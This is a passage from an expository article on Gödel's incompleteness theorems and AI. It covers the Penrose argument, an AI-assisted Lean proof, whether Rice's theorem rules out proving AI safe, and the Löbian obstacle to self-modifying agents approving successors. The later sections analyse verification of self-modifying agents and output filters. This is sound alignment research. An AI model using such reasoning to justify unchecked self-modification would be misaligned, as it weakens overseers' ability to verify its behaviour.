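The example is coherent, but it does not save Penrose's argument. The oracle makes assertions only about Turing machines, so it does not assert its belief in its own soundness. Penrose's mathematician must conclude "if I am F, then the Gödel sentence of F′ is true" and count that conclusion among the results of the methods in question. The conclusion is about the mathematician and is not a Π1 sentence, so the restriction that prevents the paradox also seems to exclude a step the argument needs.

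Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, locates the difficulty in the notions of truth and provability. A typed notion of truth applies only to sentences that do not contain the word "true". This restriction avoids the liar paradox, and the typed notion is enough for Lucas's argument and for Gödel's disjunction. Penrose's second argument requires type-free notions, which also apply to sentences about truth and provability. Koellner studies DTK, a consistent system with such notions. Gödel's disjunction is provable in DTK, but Penrose's argument is invalid there, and neither half of the disjunction is provable or refutable. Koellner also gives reasons to think that other plausible theories of truth would do no better.

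Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, likewise finds that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formalisation of Penrose's new argument. Stern does construct a theory in which Penrose's general strategy yields a sound argument, but considers that argument intuitively implausible. Whether different assumptions could yield a convincing argument of this kind remains open. Gödel expected that a solution to the paradoxes would lead to a proof that the mind is not a machine.

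### What does AI mathematics show?

Penrose saw wider limits on computers than Lucas did. Lucas allowed that machines might outdo people in nearly every respect and claimed only that each would have one weakness. Penrose did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could hold the kind of fluent, intelligent conversation he had written for one in his book, and he expected that, in most cases, sensitive enough questioning would eventually expose a computer's lack of understanding.

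AI systems now hold such conversations and prove famous conjectures. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's language model, Claude. He released it as code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, without a paper (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

The code is 17 million lines long. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people compiled the code successfully. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code is exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

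A person and a machine did this work together. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's release of 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt. The October results are therefore better evidence of what AI can do with little human help.

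The November proof also settles Koellner's example. PA with the Riemann hypothesis added is consistent, so its Gödel sentence is true. People could not see this in 2018, but now they can, thanks to a proof that a machine helped find and other machines checked.

Two months before that proof, *LLMs and self-referentiality* (Aaronson, 2026) discussed what AI's success implies about self-reference. Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had persuaded many readers, including Aaronson, that self-reference was the key to intelligence. Penrose also thought AI's prospects depended on self-reference, but he expected it to be an obstacle. Aaronson points out that nobody had to build self-reference into the models that now outperform most people at most well-defined intellectual tasks. The models can discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem because they learned to discuss everything else in their training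 data. He calls Penrose's claim about AI incorrect but leaves open whether consciousness depends on exotic physics. That is a separate question, since a machine could match every human proof without being conscious.

The practical prediction has failed, but the in-principle argument never implied that any particular famous problem was beyond machines. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that the hypothesis is a theorem of the formal system that Lean uses. If that system is consistent, it still does not prove its own Gödel sentence. No finite list of AI proofs could show that a machine can prove everything an idealised mind could.

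The same limitation applies to evidence from human mathematics. The philosopher Tim Maudlin pointed out that any person's total output is finite, so some program could reproduce it. Penrose replied that by this standard no observations could support a physical theory, since astronomers also have only finitely many data points. This is a good reply, but it means AI proofs can count as evidence too. Penrose thought it very unlikely that either evolution or AI research would produce an algorithm with the mathematical abilities of humans. His view is considerably less convincing now that some AI systems have acquired much of their mathematical ability from general training, although none is known to match everything humans could in principle prove.

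## Do the theorems limit AI, or rule out proving that an AI is safe?

The theorems limit AI systems only as they limit every computer program, and they do not prevent anyone from proving that a particular AI system is safe. Several recent papers and news articles conclude otherwise. Most of them claim that mathematics limits what AI can do or what anyone can check about it, not that human minds escape the theorems, as Lucas and Penrose claimed. They often rely less on Gödel than on two related results about programs, the halting problem and Rice's theorem.

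### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs eventually stop and others run forever. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, which of these will happen. Alan Turing's work of 1936 established that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose that some program H could. Then we could write a program D that takes the text of a program p and does the following:

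1. Use H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text.
2. If H outputs "halts", loop forever. If H outputs "runs forever", stop.

When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H outputs "halts" for this case and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

The unsolvability of the halting problem implies a version of the first incompleteness theorem. "Program p halts" is a Σ1 sentence. If a Σ1-sound system proved either that sentence or its negation for every program, a computer could solve the halting problem by searching the system's proofs for the answer. So every such system leaves some sentence of this kind undecided.

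In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to semantic properties, which depend only on a program's behaviour, such as whether it correctly identifies prime numbers. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. For example, a computer can easily check whether a program's description has at most 100 states (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*).

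Safety depends on a program's behaviour, so a similar argument applies. For any harmless calculation, we can write a program that runs the calculation and then does something unsafe. This program is unsafe if and only if the calculation halts. A checker that correctly classified every program as safe or unsafe would therefore solve the halting problem.

### Every program versus one program

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used this argument in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), and many news reports concluded that safe AI is mathematically impossible. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge pointed out in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas developers want to know about the program they have written. CSER's example is a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes,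 and anyone can see that it does nothing else. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

Rice's theorem establishes that for every checker there is a program it fails to classify correctly. Concluding that there is a program every checker fails on reverses the order of "every" and "there is", the same mistake that leads people to conclude from Gödel's theorem that there are truths nobody can ever prove. No single program can be undecidable in Rice's sense, because either a checker that always outputs "safe" or one that always outputs "unsafe" is right about it, even if we do not know which.

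Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive AI systems "infallibly, completely, and tractably", but then makes the stronger claim that any system with general intelligence is beyond algorithmic certification. Yet the paper concedes that one fixed system can be verified at one instant, and the rest of the argument concerns systems that modify themselves. Gumbau Mezquita correctly derives from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can determine, for every system and every method of self-modification, whether a safety property will survive the next change. But a designer can choose a method whose effects are provable. For example, a program might rewrite everything except a final filter on its outputs. Its behaviour could keep changing, but it would provably never send anything that the filter blocks. Whether an agent can approve a successor by proof is a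 separate question, which depends on Löb's theorem.

Alfonseca and colleagues also assumed that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs. CSER replied that engineers could design an AI not to do this, and that useful problems do not require it. But even a system that runs arbitrary programs can have provable properties. For example, suppose a program runs any program it receives for a million steps, then prints "yes" if that program has stopped and "no" if it hasn't. If the program being run has no access to the printer, we can prove that nothing else is ever printed.

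Incompleteness does limit verification. "This program never enters a harmful state" is a Π1 sentence, because it means that the program passes a mechanical check at every step on every input. Suppose a consistent system proved this sentence for every harmless program. A computer could then search for such a proof while also running the program on more and more inputs to look for a harmful state. One of the two searches would always succeed, so the computer could correctly classify every program as harmful or harmless, which no computer can do. So every consistent system fails to prove some harmless programs harmless.

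Developers can accept this limitation and use only programs that come with a proof. Many programming languages already reject some harmless programs to exclude certain kinds of error. Because the sentence is Π1, the system that proves it needs only to be consistent, not sound.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, recommend a similar approach. They accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but argue that developers can build provably aligned models from a finite set of proven operations. They also want to require that the model always finish in finite time. *The Verification Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accurately cites their paper as evidence that no universal algorithm can guarantee safe behaviour, but omits their main conclusion that safety should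 be a guaranteed property of the architecture.

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues make a larger leap in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025). They argue that a general AI must be able to run any computation, so it will meet true statements that its formal framework does not prove and will have to fall back on heuristics with possibly unpredictable results. They conclude that nobody can entirely control its behaviour. But an unprovable statement need not make behaviour unpredictable, since a program can output "don't know" whenever it fails to find a proof within an hour. The argument also treats an AI as a set of axioms when it infers incompleteness, which is a property of theories, from a computer's ability to run any program.

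### What proofs about real software assume

Engineers have proved important properties of software that people use. seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as its specification requires. The proof implies that every call to the kernel finishes, which answers a halting question for this particular program. The kernel runs other people's programs, and the proof applies whatever those programs do.

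The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware works, the compiler translates the C code correctly, and the start-up code and a small amount of assembly code are correct. For some processors, later work removed the compiler assumption by checking the compiled code itself.

CompCert, developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, is a compiler for the C language. Its main theorem is that if a source program has well-defined behaviour and CompCert succeeds in compiling it, the compiled program behaves as the source program prescribes. This covers infinitely many source programs, including ones nobody can analyse. The proof shows that the compiled program halts if the source program halts, and runs forever if the source program runs forever, without determining which of these happens. The proof assumes that the formal descriptions of C and of the processor's instructions are accurate, and that unverified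 tools such as the assembler and linker work correctly.

Both proofs also depend on a proof checker and its underlying logic. If that logic is consistent, then by the second theorem it cannot prove its own consistency, so users have to trust it on other grounds, as they do the logic behind any mathematical proof. Even a correct proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which might not describe what people want.

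Nobody has a comparable proof that a large language model is safe. One obstacle is that nobody knows how to specify precisely what counts as harmless behaviour in the outside world. Another is the size of the models. Gumbau Mezquita emphasises that checking every case of a finite system can take far too long, even if a computer could do it in principle. CSER also warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences that are hard to foresee in practice. These are good reasons to doubt that a proof is coming soon, but they do not follow from Rice's theorem or Gödel's.

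### A program built to defeat an AI

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, present a more careful argument for a limit on AI. They prove that no AI system can have all three of the following properties, as they define them:

- The system is **accurate** if it never gives a wrong answer. It may abstain by answering "don't know".
- The system is **trusted** by a group of people if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
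- The system is **human-level** if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving that problem too.

Their main example is the task of deciding whether a program is "well-behaved", which means that it halts on every input. Let A be an AI system for this task, and assume for simplicity that A always halts and always gives the same answer to the same question. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program P that works as follows:

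1. Run A on the text of P.
2. If A outputs "well-behaved", loop forever.
3. Otherwise, stop.

P can refer to its own text by the same kind of construction that produces Gödel's sentence G. The proof then has three steps:

1. Suppose A outputs "well-behaved" for P. Then P loops forever, so A is wrong. If A is accurate, this does not happen.
2. So if A is accurate, it outputs something else, and P stops. P is therefore well-behaved.
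3. An accurate A cannot output "not well-behaved" either, since that would be false. It must abstain.

People who trust A assume that it is accurate, so they can use this argument to conclude that P is well-behaved. A never reaches that conclusion, so it is not human-level by the definition above.

The full theorem also covers systems that are random or that sometimes run forever. In that version, the new program takes as input another program and a purported record of A's run on it, and checks the record instead of running A. If the record is genuine and A classified the other program as well-behaved, the new program runs that program on the same input and changes the result. If A is accurate, the new program always finishes. But if A ever classified the new program itself as well-behaved, the new program would run itself forever when given its own code and the record of that classification.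 Panigrahy and Sharan state that A "can never output" this answer, which is true of the accurate systems their theorem covers. An inaccurate A could output it, but would be wrong.

The same trick works for other properties, including safety. One can build a program that runs A on its own code, does something harmful if A outputs "harmless", and otherwise does nothing. The proof requires that A always halts and does nothing harmful itself.

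The trick also works for decidable questions, which a computer can settle by running a program for long enough. For any time limit N, Panigrahy and Sharan describe a program that stops if A outputs "does not halt within N steps" and loops forever otherwise. If A gave that output quickly, the program would stop before the limit and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore cannot give the correct answer until almost N steps have passed, while people who trust A can prove that answer in a few lines. The effect comes from making the question depend on A's answer.

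### Where the human's advantage comes from

The proof that P halts uses the premise that A is accurate. Without this premise, people can prove only "if A is accurate, P halts". A reasoning system can prove this conditional too, just as PA proves Con(PA) → G. This is Putnam's objection to the argument that humans surpass machines. Panigrahy and Sharan define trust in a way that gives the premise to the people but not to the system, and then compare what each can conclude.

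They acknowledge that trust is also only an assumption. If people trust an inaccurate system, A might output "well-behaved" for P. P would then loop forever, even though people had "proved" that it halts.

Getting P right doesn't take human insight either. A very simple program could run P, wait for it to stop and then output "well-behaved". This program is much less capable than A on most questions, but it succeeds here because P does the opposite of what A predicts, regardless of what other programs predict.

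Suppose A searches for proofs in PA up to some large length, and outputs "well-behaved" if it finds a proof that the program in question is well-behaved. We can give the system the missing premise in two ways.

We could build a new system, A′, that searches for proofs from PA together with the axiom "A is accurate". A′ finds the short proof above and correctly outputs "well-behaved" for P. But A′ fails in the same way on its own program, P′. Panigrahy and Sharan themselves note that each extension only moves the problem one step further. Extending A to A′ parallels the move from PA to PA + Con(PA).

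Or we could build a system A* with the axiom "A* is accurate", so that the axiom covers the system that uses it. Let P* be the program that does the opposite of what A* predicts. A* finds the short proof and outputs "well-behaved" for P*, so P* loops forever and the axiom is false. A*'s axioms are also inconsistent, because PA can prove by calculation what A* outputs, and hence that P* never halts. W, the extension of PA with soundness axioms that covered themselves, was inconsistent in the same way.

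A person in A's position would do no better. Suppose Ann is a careful programmer who always replies within a day. Someone writes a program that shows Ann its text, waits a day, then loops forever if she answered "well-behaved" and otherwise stops. If Ann is accurate, she does not give that answer, so the program stops. An AI that trusts Ann can conclude this and output "well-behaved". Ann can follow the same reasoning, but she would make the answer false by giving it. After the day has passed, she can safely say that the program stopped, just as A′ can give the right answer about P.

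Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem shows that an accurate reasoner cannot correctly answer a question when giving the correct answer would make it false, but that others who trust the reasoner can. The theorem does not rank humans above machines, because if the roles in its definitions are reversed, a person who is accurate and trusted by an AI is not an "AI-level" reasoner.

Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from Lucas and Penrose's and write that they are not arguing for the strict superiority of human reasoning, noting that people make mistakes and have limited resources. They also describe the result as a worst case, since an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and they allow that all three goals may be compatible under looser definitions. Their definition of "human-level" requires a system to match people on every problem, including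 problems built to defeat it, so a system could fall short of it and still outperform every human mathematician.

### Must language models hallucinate?

A language model hallucinates when it presents false or unsupported statements as fact. Some papers use computability theory to argue that this is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) summarises two of them from 2024.

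Xu and colleagues define hallucination as a mismatch between a model's output and a computable function that gives the correct answers. They prove that no model can learn all computable functions, so every model's output differs from some of them. But the function can differ from model to model, so the result does not identify any question that all models must get wrong. Their definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination unless it is the correct answer. Panigrahy and Sharan's system A abstains on P and so gives no false answer. A limit on computation can force a system to choose between abstaining and risking an error, but it does not force the system to make something up.

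Banerjee and colleagues use Gödel's theorem to argue that a language model cannot verify its own answers because its training data are incomplete. The data do omit many facts, but that makes them incomplete in the everyday sense, not the logician's, and Gödel's theorem isn't needed to show that a model may lack information.

Karpowicz's own theorem comes from mechanism design, the mathematical study of rules for combining information from self-interested parties. The theorem treats the parts of a language model as competitors, each trying to influence the answer. When they compete over a fact they all hold, no way of combining their reports can satisfy four conditions at once: the parts report truthfully, the combination adds no confidence beyond what they supply, every relevant part contributes, and the answer is the best one the available knowledge supports.

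"Hallucination" here means excess confidence, which can accompany a correct answer. Karpowicz states that the theorem does not prove that any output is false. The paper compares the result to Gödel's theorem, but it calls the comparison speculation and says it is neither a premise nor a consequence of the formal results. Citing the paper as a case of incompleteness in language models would therefore be a mistake.

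### Mathematical ceilings in the press

InternetUA's Ukrainian news article *Межа суперінтелекту* ("The Limit of Superintelligence", 2026) claims that the halting problem refutes the idea of a technological singularity. This follows only because the article takes the singularity to mean that self-improving machines will solve every problem. A machine could far surpass people without solving the halting problem for every program, and nobody has shown that people can do that either. The article also infers from Rice's theorem that no AI could fully check another AI and guarantee its safety, but the theorem implies only that no AI could do this for all others.

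The same error appears in the headline of an October 2026 Russian-language article, *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI has been proved mathematically"). The article correctly describes Rice's theorem as a limit on programs that analyse arbitrary code, but concludes that nobody can prove an AI will always behave safely. It attributes the finding to a study in the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society*, the journal that published Rice's theorem in 1953.

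The article's other argument is that some problems take too long to solve. Its example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, and it says that a computer would need 77 years for 20 cities. That is the time needed to try every route. A method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 takes roughly 400 million steps for 20 cities, which a laptop can carry out in seconds. Verifying a large AI system may still be too slow in practice, but counting the cases that the crudest method would check does not show this.

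## What is the Löbian obstacle?

The Löbian obstacle is a problem for an agent that acts only on proofs in some formal system T. Such an agent cannot directly approve a successor (an agent it builds or a later version of itself) that also acts only on proofs in T. Direct approval would require T to prove that certain sentences are true if T proves them, and by Löb's theorem T can prove this only for sentences it already proves.

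The Löbian obstacle appears when one formalises "tiling" agents in the most straightforward way (Yudkowsky, 2013, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*). Tiling agents approve successors with very similar designs and the same goals, generation after generation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle in a 2013 draft paper. Yudkowsky had spoken about the underlying problem in 2011. The post *AI reflection problem* summarises it as how to build an AI that can prove things about its own proofs and modify itself on that basis.

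### Where the proof breaks down

Suppose an agent takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action achieves its goal. It considers building a successor that has the same goal and follows the same rule, but uses a system T′. The parent needs to prove that building the successor achieves the goal, and the natural argument has three steps:

1. The successor takes an action only if T′ proves that the action achieves the goal. The parent can prove this by reading the successor's code.
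2. If T′ proves that an action achieves the goal, then it does.
3. So every action that the successor takes achieves the goal.

Step 2 is the soundness schema for T′, limited to sentences about the successor's actions. If T′ is the same system as T, then by Löb's theorem T proves step 2 for an action only if T already proves that the action achieves the goal. The parent would therefore have to prove that every action open to the successor achieves the goal, including the disastrous ones.

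Giving the successor a stronger theory T′ does not help. If T′ proves everything that T proves, and T can verify this, then a proof in T that T′ is sound would also show that T is sound.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) derives the obstacle for a slightly different agent, which has a safe default policy, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a valid proof that the action is at least as good as the default. People who believe that T is sound can see that this agent always does at least as well as its default policy. The agent cannot use the same argument to approve a copy of itself. By Löb's theorem, it would first have to prove that every action is at least as good as the copy's default, which would make that default the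 worst possible policy.

In this model, an agent that leaves its own code unchanged is also choosing a successor, so the obstacle applies to trusting itself as well as to building new agents.

### An example with two registers

An example adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper shows the failing step. A machine has two registers that can each hold a whole number. The payoff is 20 if the two numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12, 0 if the registers stay empty, and −1000 if they hold anything else. The correct numbers are 2 and 6.

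The parent can leave the registers empty or build a successor. The successor writes x and y only if it finds a proof in T that x + y = 8 and xy = 12. The parent builds the successor only if it can prove in T that the payoff will not be negative. It might try to argue as follows:

1. If the successor writes nothing, the payoff is 0.
2. If the successor writes x and y, then T proves that x + y = 8 and xy = 12.
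3. In that case, x + y = 8 and xy = 12. **This step fails.**
4. So the payoff is either 20 or 0.

The first two lines follow from the successor's code. To see why the third fails, take the numbers 3 and 5, which add up to 8 but multiply to 15. The parent has to rule out the successor writing them, so T would have to prove that T does not prove "3 + 5 = 8 and 3 × 5 = 12". T refutes that sentence, so T can prove the sentence only if T is inconsistent. The parent therefore needs a proof of Con(T), which T does not have if it is consistent. Without that proof, the parent leaves the registers empty and gets 0, although the successor would have earned 20.

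If T is consistent, the successor never writes 3 and 5. The parent has found nothing wrong with the successor, and the parent's failure to find a proof is not evidence that the successor is dangerous.

### Trusting a successor whose actions one cannot predict

The register problem has easy solutions. The parent could solve the equations itself, or run the successor's search and see that it ends with 2 and 6. It could also build a successor that checks the numbers by adding and multiplying them before writing them, instead of relying on a proof. These solutions work because the goal is easy to check and the parent can do all the successor's work.

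A parent usually has more reason to build a successor if the successor can do things it can't. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore adopted the principle that a parent should be able to approve a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. They call this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge's account of how the editor John Campbell rejected a story about a greater-than-human intelligence with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else".

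Someone who cannot predict a system's particular actions can still know more abstract facts about its behavior. *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make against Garry Kasparov, but they understood its search well enough to be confident that it was trying to win. In the theory of tiling agents, the parent likewise makes only general statements of the form "for every action, if the successor takes it, then …". The absence of the soundness schema matters so much because the schema is the obvious way to prove such statements.

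### A chain of weaker and weaker successors

A parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Fallenstein and Soares describe a sequence of systems that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed earlier. T₀ is ZFC, and each later system adds uniform reflection for the one before. An agent that uses T₇ can therefore prove the instances of T₆'s soundness it needs to approve a successor that uses T₆. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and cannot justify another rewrite in this way.

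Starting with an infinite ordinal does not solve the problem. Let T_ω combine all the systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. An agent that uses T_ω can approve a successor with T₁₀₀₀ or T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, but it has to pick some finite number, and each later successor must have a smaller one. An agent that starts with T_ω₊₁ can first build a successor with T_ω, which then has to make the same choice. Larger ordinals allow more such choices, but ordinals cannot decrease forever, so the chain of approved successors must end after finitely many generations, even if the number cannot be known in advance.

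The successors also lose mathematical ability. Suppose the sequence starts with PA instead of ZFC. A parent that uses PA with uniform reflection for PA can prove Goodstein's theorem, so it can guarantee that a program computing Goodstein sequences will halt for every starting number, but its successor, which uses PA alone, cannot.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed a chain that continues forever, with each system proving that the next one is sound. Fallenstein notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that these systems are consistent but unsound. For example, they prove that ZFC is inconsistent, much as PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that PA is inconsistent.

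### The procrastination paradox

The procrastination paradox shows why no such infinite chain can be sound. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button at some time. At each step the agent can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that somebody will press it afterwards. Either way, somebody presses the button, so it is fine to wait. The agent reasons this way at every step, so it never presses the button.

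This argument relies on the agent trusting its later self's proofs. According to *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, the flaw is that each agent's logical system treats the next one as sound.

We can turn this into a proof about formal systems. Suppose that a computer can list the systems T₀, T₁, T₂, …, that each contains PA, and that each proves the next one sound. Agent n searches the proofs in Tₙ up to some generous length for a proof that a later agent will press the button. It presses the button itself only if it finds none. Then Tₙ proves the following:

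1. Agent n + 1 presses the button unless it finds a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that a later agent will.
2. If it finds such a proof, a later agent will press the button, because Tₙ₊₁ is sound.
3. So some agent after agent n presses the button.

This proof is short, and if every agent searches long enough to find it, no agent ever presses the button. But "some agent after agent n presses the button" is a Σ1 sentence, because each agent's search is finite and a computer can check the result. Every system in the sequence therefore proves a false Σ1 sentence. The systems may still be consistent, in which case their models contain a non-standard "agent" that comes after all the ordinary ones and presses the button.

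The finite chain from T₇ to T₀ avoids the paradox. An agent using T₇ may leave the button to its successor, but the agent using T₀ cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button. Similarly, an agent using ZFC at every step cannot prove that its later self's proofs are correct, so it presses the button immediately. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox".

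An agent's rule for choosing actions can also make it trust T too much. Suppose we try to avoid the obstacle by letting an agent take any "acceptable" action, where an action is acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. The diagonal lemma makes this circular definition possible. By this definition, any action that T proves acceptable is acceptable. T can prove this implication for each action, so by Löb's theorem it proves that every action is acceptable, including harmful ones.

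A good solution to the obstacle must let the parent trust its successors enough to approve useful ones, but not so much that it can justify waiting forever.

### What the obstacle assumes

The derivation depends on four assumptions:

- The agent acts only when it has a proof that the action achieves its goal.
- It approves the successor in general and in advance, with one proof that covers whatever the successor might do.
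- The successor's system is at least as strong as the parent's.
- The parent's system meets the conditions of Löb's theorem.

Rejecting any of these assumptions avoids the conclusion, but usually has drawbacks. Dan Willard's self-verifying systems, for instance, do not meet the conditions of Löb's theorem, but their arithmetic is so weak that an agent using them would find it hard to reason about programs. Most proposals keep ordinary arithmetic and change something else.

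### Checking each proof, or predicting each action

The simplest way around the obstacle is for the parent to check each action instead of approving the successor in advance. Before each action, the successor sends the parent a proof in T that the action achieves the goal. If the proof is valid, the parent has then proved this itself and doesn't need the soundness schema. In the register example, the successor would propose 2 and 6 with a proof, and the parent would accept.

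Fallenstein and Soares's agent already treats its untrusted component this way. That component can be far better than the rest of the agent at finding proofs, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The drawback is that the parent cannot hand control to its successor and shut down, and it cannot accept proofs that use axioms it lacks.

A designer can also leave the checker in place while replacing everything else. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) considers an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. It could require a proof that the new version is safe until the next replacement, and compare the two versions' code to confirm that the replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, is unchanged. The designers then need to establish only once that the checker accepts only valid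 proofs and that the conclusions of valid proofs are true. But this system can never improve its replacement mechanism.

In special cases, a parent can approve a successor by proving exactly what it will do. *a simple model of the loebstacle* describes a sequence of agents that all use PA. Each agent can quit for a payoff of 0, explode for a payoff of −10, or continue. Agent n receives 2⁻ⁿ for continuing, plus the value of the next agent's choice. If every agent continues, agent 0 receives 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.

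Each agent goes through a list of claims such as "continuing is worth at least 1" and takes the action in the first claim that PA proves. The order of the list turns out to be crucial:

- Suppose the next agent begins with the false claim that exploding is worth more than −10. It will not find a proof, because PA is consistent. But PA cannot prove that there is no such proof, so the current agent cannot rule out an explosion, and it quits if its list includes a suitable claim about quitting.
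- Suppose instead that every agent begins with a claim that continuing is worth some amount just below its maximum. PA can prove that if PA proves that all the agents continue, then they all do. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that they all continue, and every agent does.

Löb's theorem makes self-trust possible in this case. According to the post, this success is fragile because the approach fails if an agent has to consider exploding before it reaches a correct claim about continuing. The solution also gives up the Vingean principle, since each agent approves the next by proving which action it will take.

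### Trust limited to Π1 goals

In Fallenstein's infinite sequence of sound systems, each parent still approves its successor in advance, but it proves only that the successor's system is consistent, not that it is sound. This is enough for goals that are Π1 sentences, because if a consistent system containing Q proves a Π1 sentence, that sentence is true.

The obvious construction defines Tₙ as PA plus the axiom Con(Tₙ₊₁), for every n, but it fails. PA proves that if PA proves all these systems inconsistent, then they are all inconsistent, because each Tₙ would prove that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent, contradicting its own extra axiom. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that they are all inconsistent, and since PA is sound, they are.

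Fallenstein's solution is to add a condition to the axiom. Tₙ is PA together with

"if n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent".

For each particular n, PA can check by calculation that n does not code such a proof, so Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁). But PA cannot prove this for all n at once, because that would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent. The argument that the obvious construction fails depends on this general statement.

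Fallenstein proves that all the systems are sound if ZFC is consistent. The main step is to suppose, within ZFC, that ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a smallest number n that codes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC. The condition in Tₙ's extra axiom is false, so the axiom adds nothing to PA. Tₙ₋₁ is then equivalent to PA + Con(PA), and so on back to T₀, which is PA with finitely many layers of consistency statements. ZFC proves that such a system is consistent. So ZFC proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. If T₀ really were inconsistent, ZFC could prove this, and would therefore prove its own consistency, which it does not do if it is consistent.

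An agent that uses T₀ can therefore approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₂, and so on without end. In the register example, T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent and therefore that T₁ never proves 3 × 5 = 12, which is all the parent needs. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world", which is a Π1 sentence if a computer could in principle check whether the world still exists at any given time.

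Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that compare total rewards over an infinite future, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose a parent wants to know that plan A earns at least as much as plan B. This holds exactly when, for any two cut-off times, A's reward up to one of them, plus the maximum possible reward after it, is at least B's reward up to the other. If a computer can calculate all these quantities exactly, this condition is a Π1 sentence.

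"Somebody will eventually press the button" is a Σ1 sentence, so this limited trust does not cover it, and the procrastination paradox does not arise. The method also relaxes the assumption that the successor is at least as strong as the parent, since Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁) and Tₙ₊₁ does not. The loss of strength is small because every successor keeps all of PA. Fallenstein shows that from some point on, all the systems have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a system's strength.

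### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper presents, lets every generation use the same system, but changes what an agent has to prove before it acts. The system, T_κ, is PA with a new symbol κ that stands for an unspecified natural number. For every sentence φ, it has this axiom:

If κ is above 0 and T_κ proves φ, then φ is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

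T_κ does not prove that κ is above 0, so it does not prove its own soundness schema, and Löb's theorem does not make it inconsistent. κ can be any natural number. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true. If T_κ's theorems are true when κ is n, then its axioms are true when κ is n + 1, and so are its theorems. By induction, its theorems are true for every value of κ.

An agent now takes an action only if T_κ proves that the action is safe for the next κ steps. Suppose it considers using one step to build a successor with the same rule. The successor will act only on proofs that its actions are safe for κ steps. The parent can infer from such a proof only that the actions are safe for κ − 1 steps. But building the successor takes one step, so if that step is safe, the total is κ steps, as required. If κ is 0, the parent has no steps to prove safe. People outside the system know that κ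 could be any number, so they can conclude that the agents remain safe for any number of steps.

This method also avoids procrastination. When the goal is for somebody to press the button within the next κ steps, an agent that waits would fail if κ were 0. T_κ does not rule out κ = 0, so the agent presses the button.

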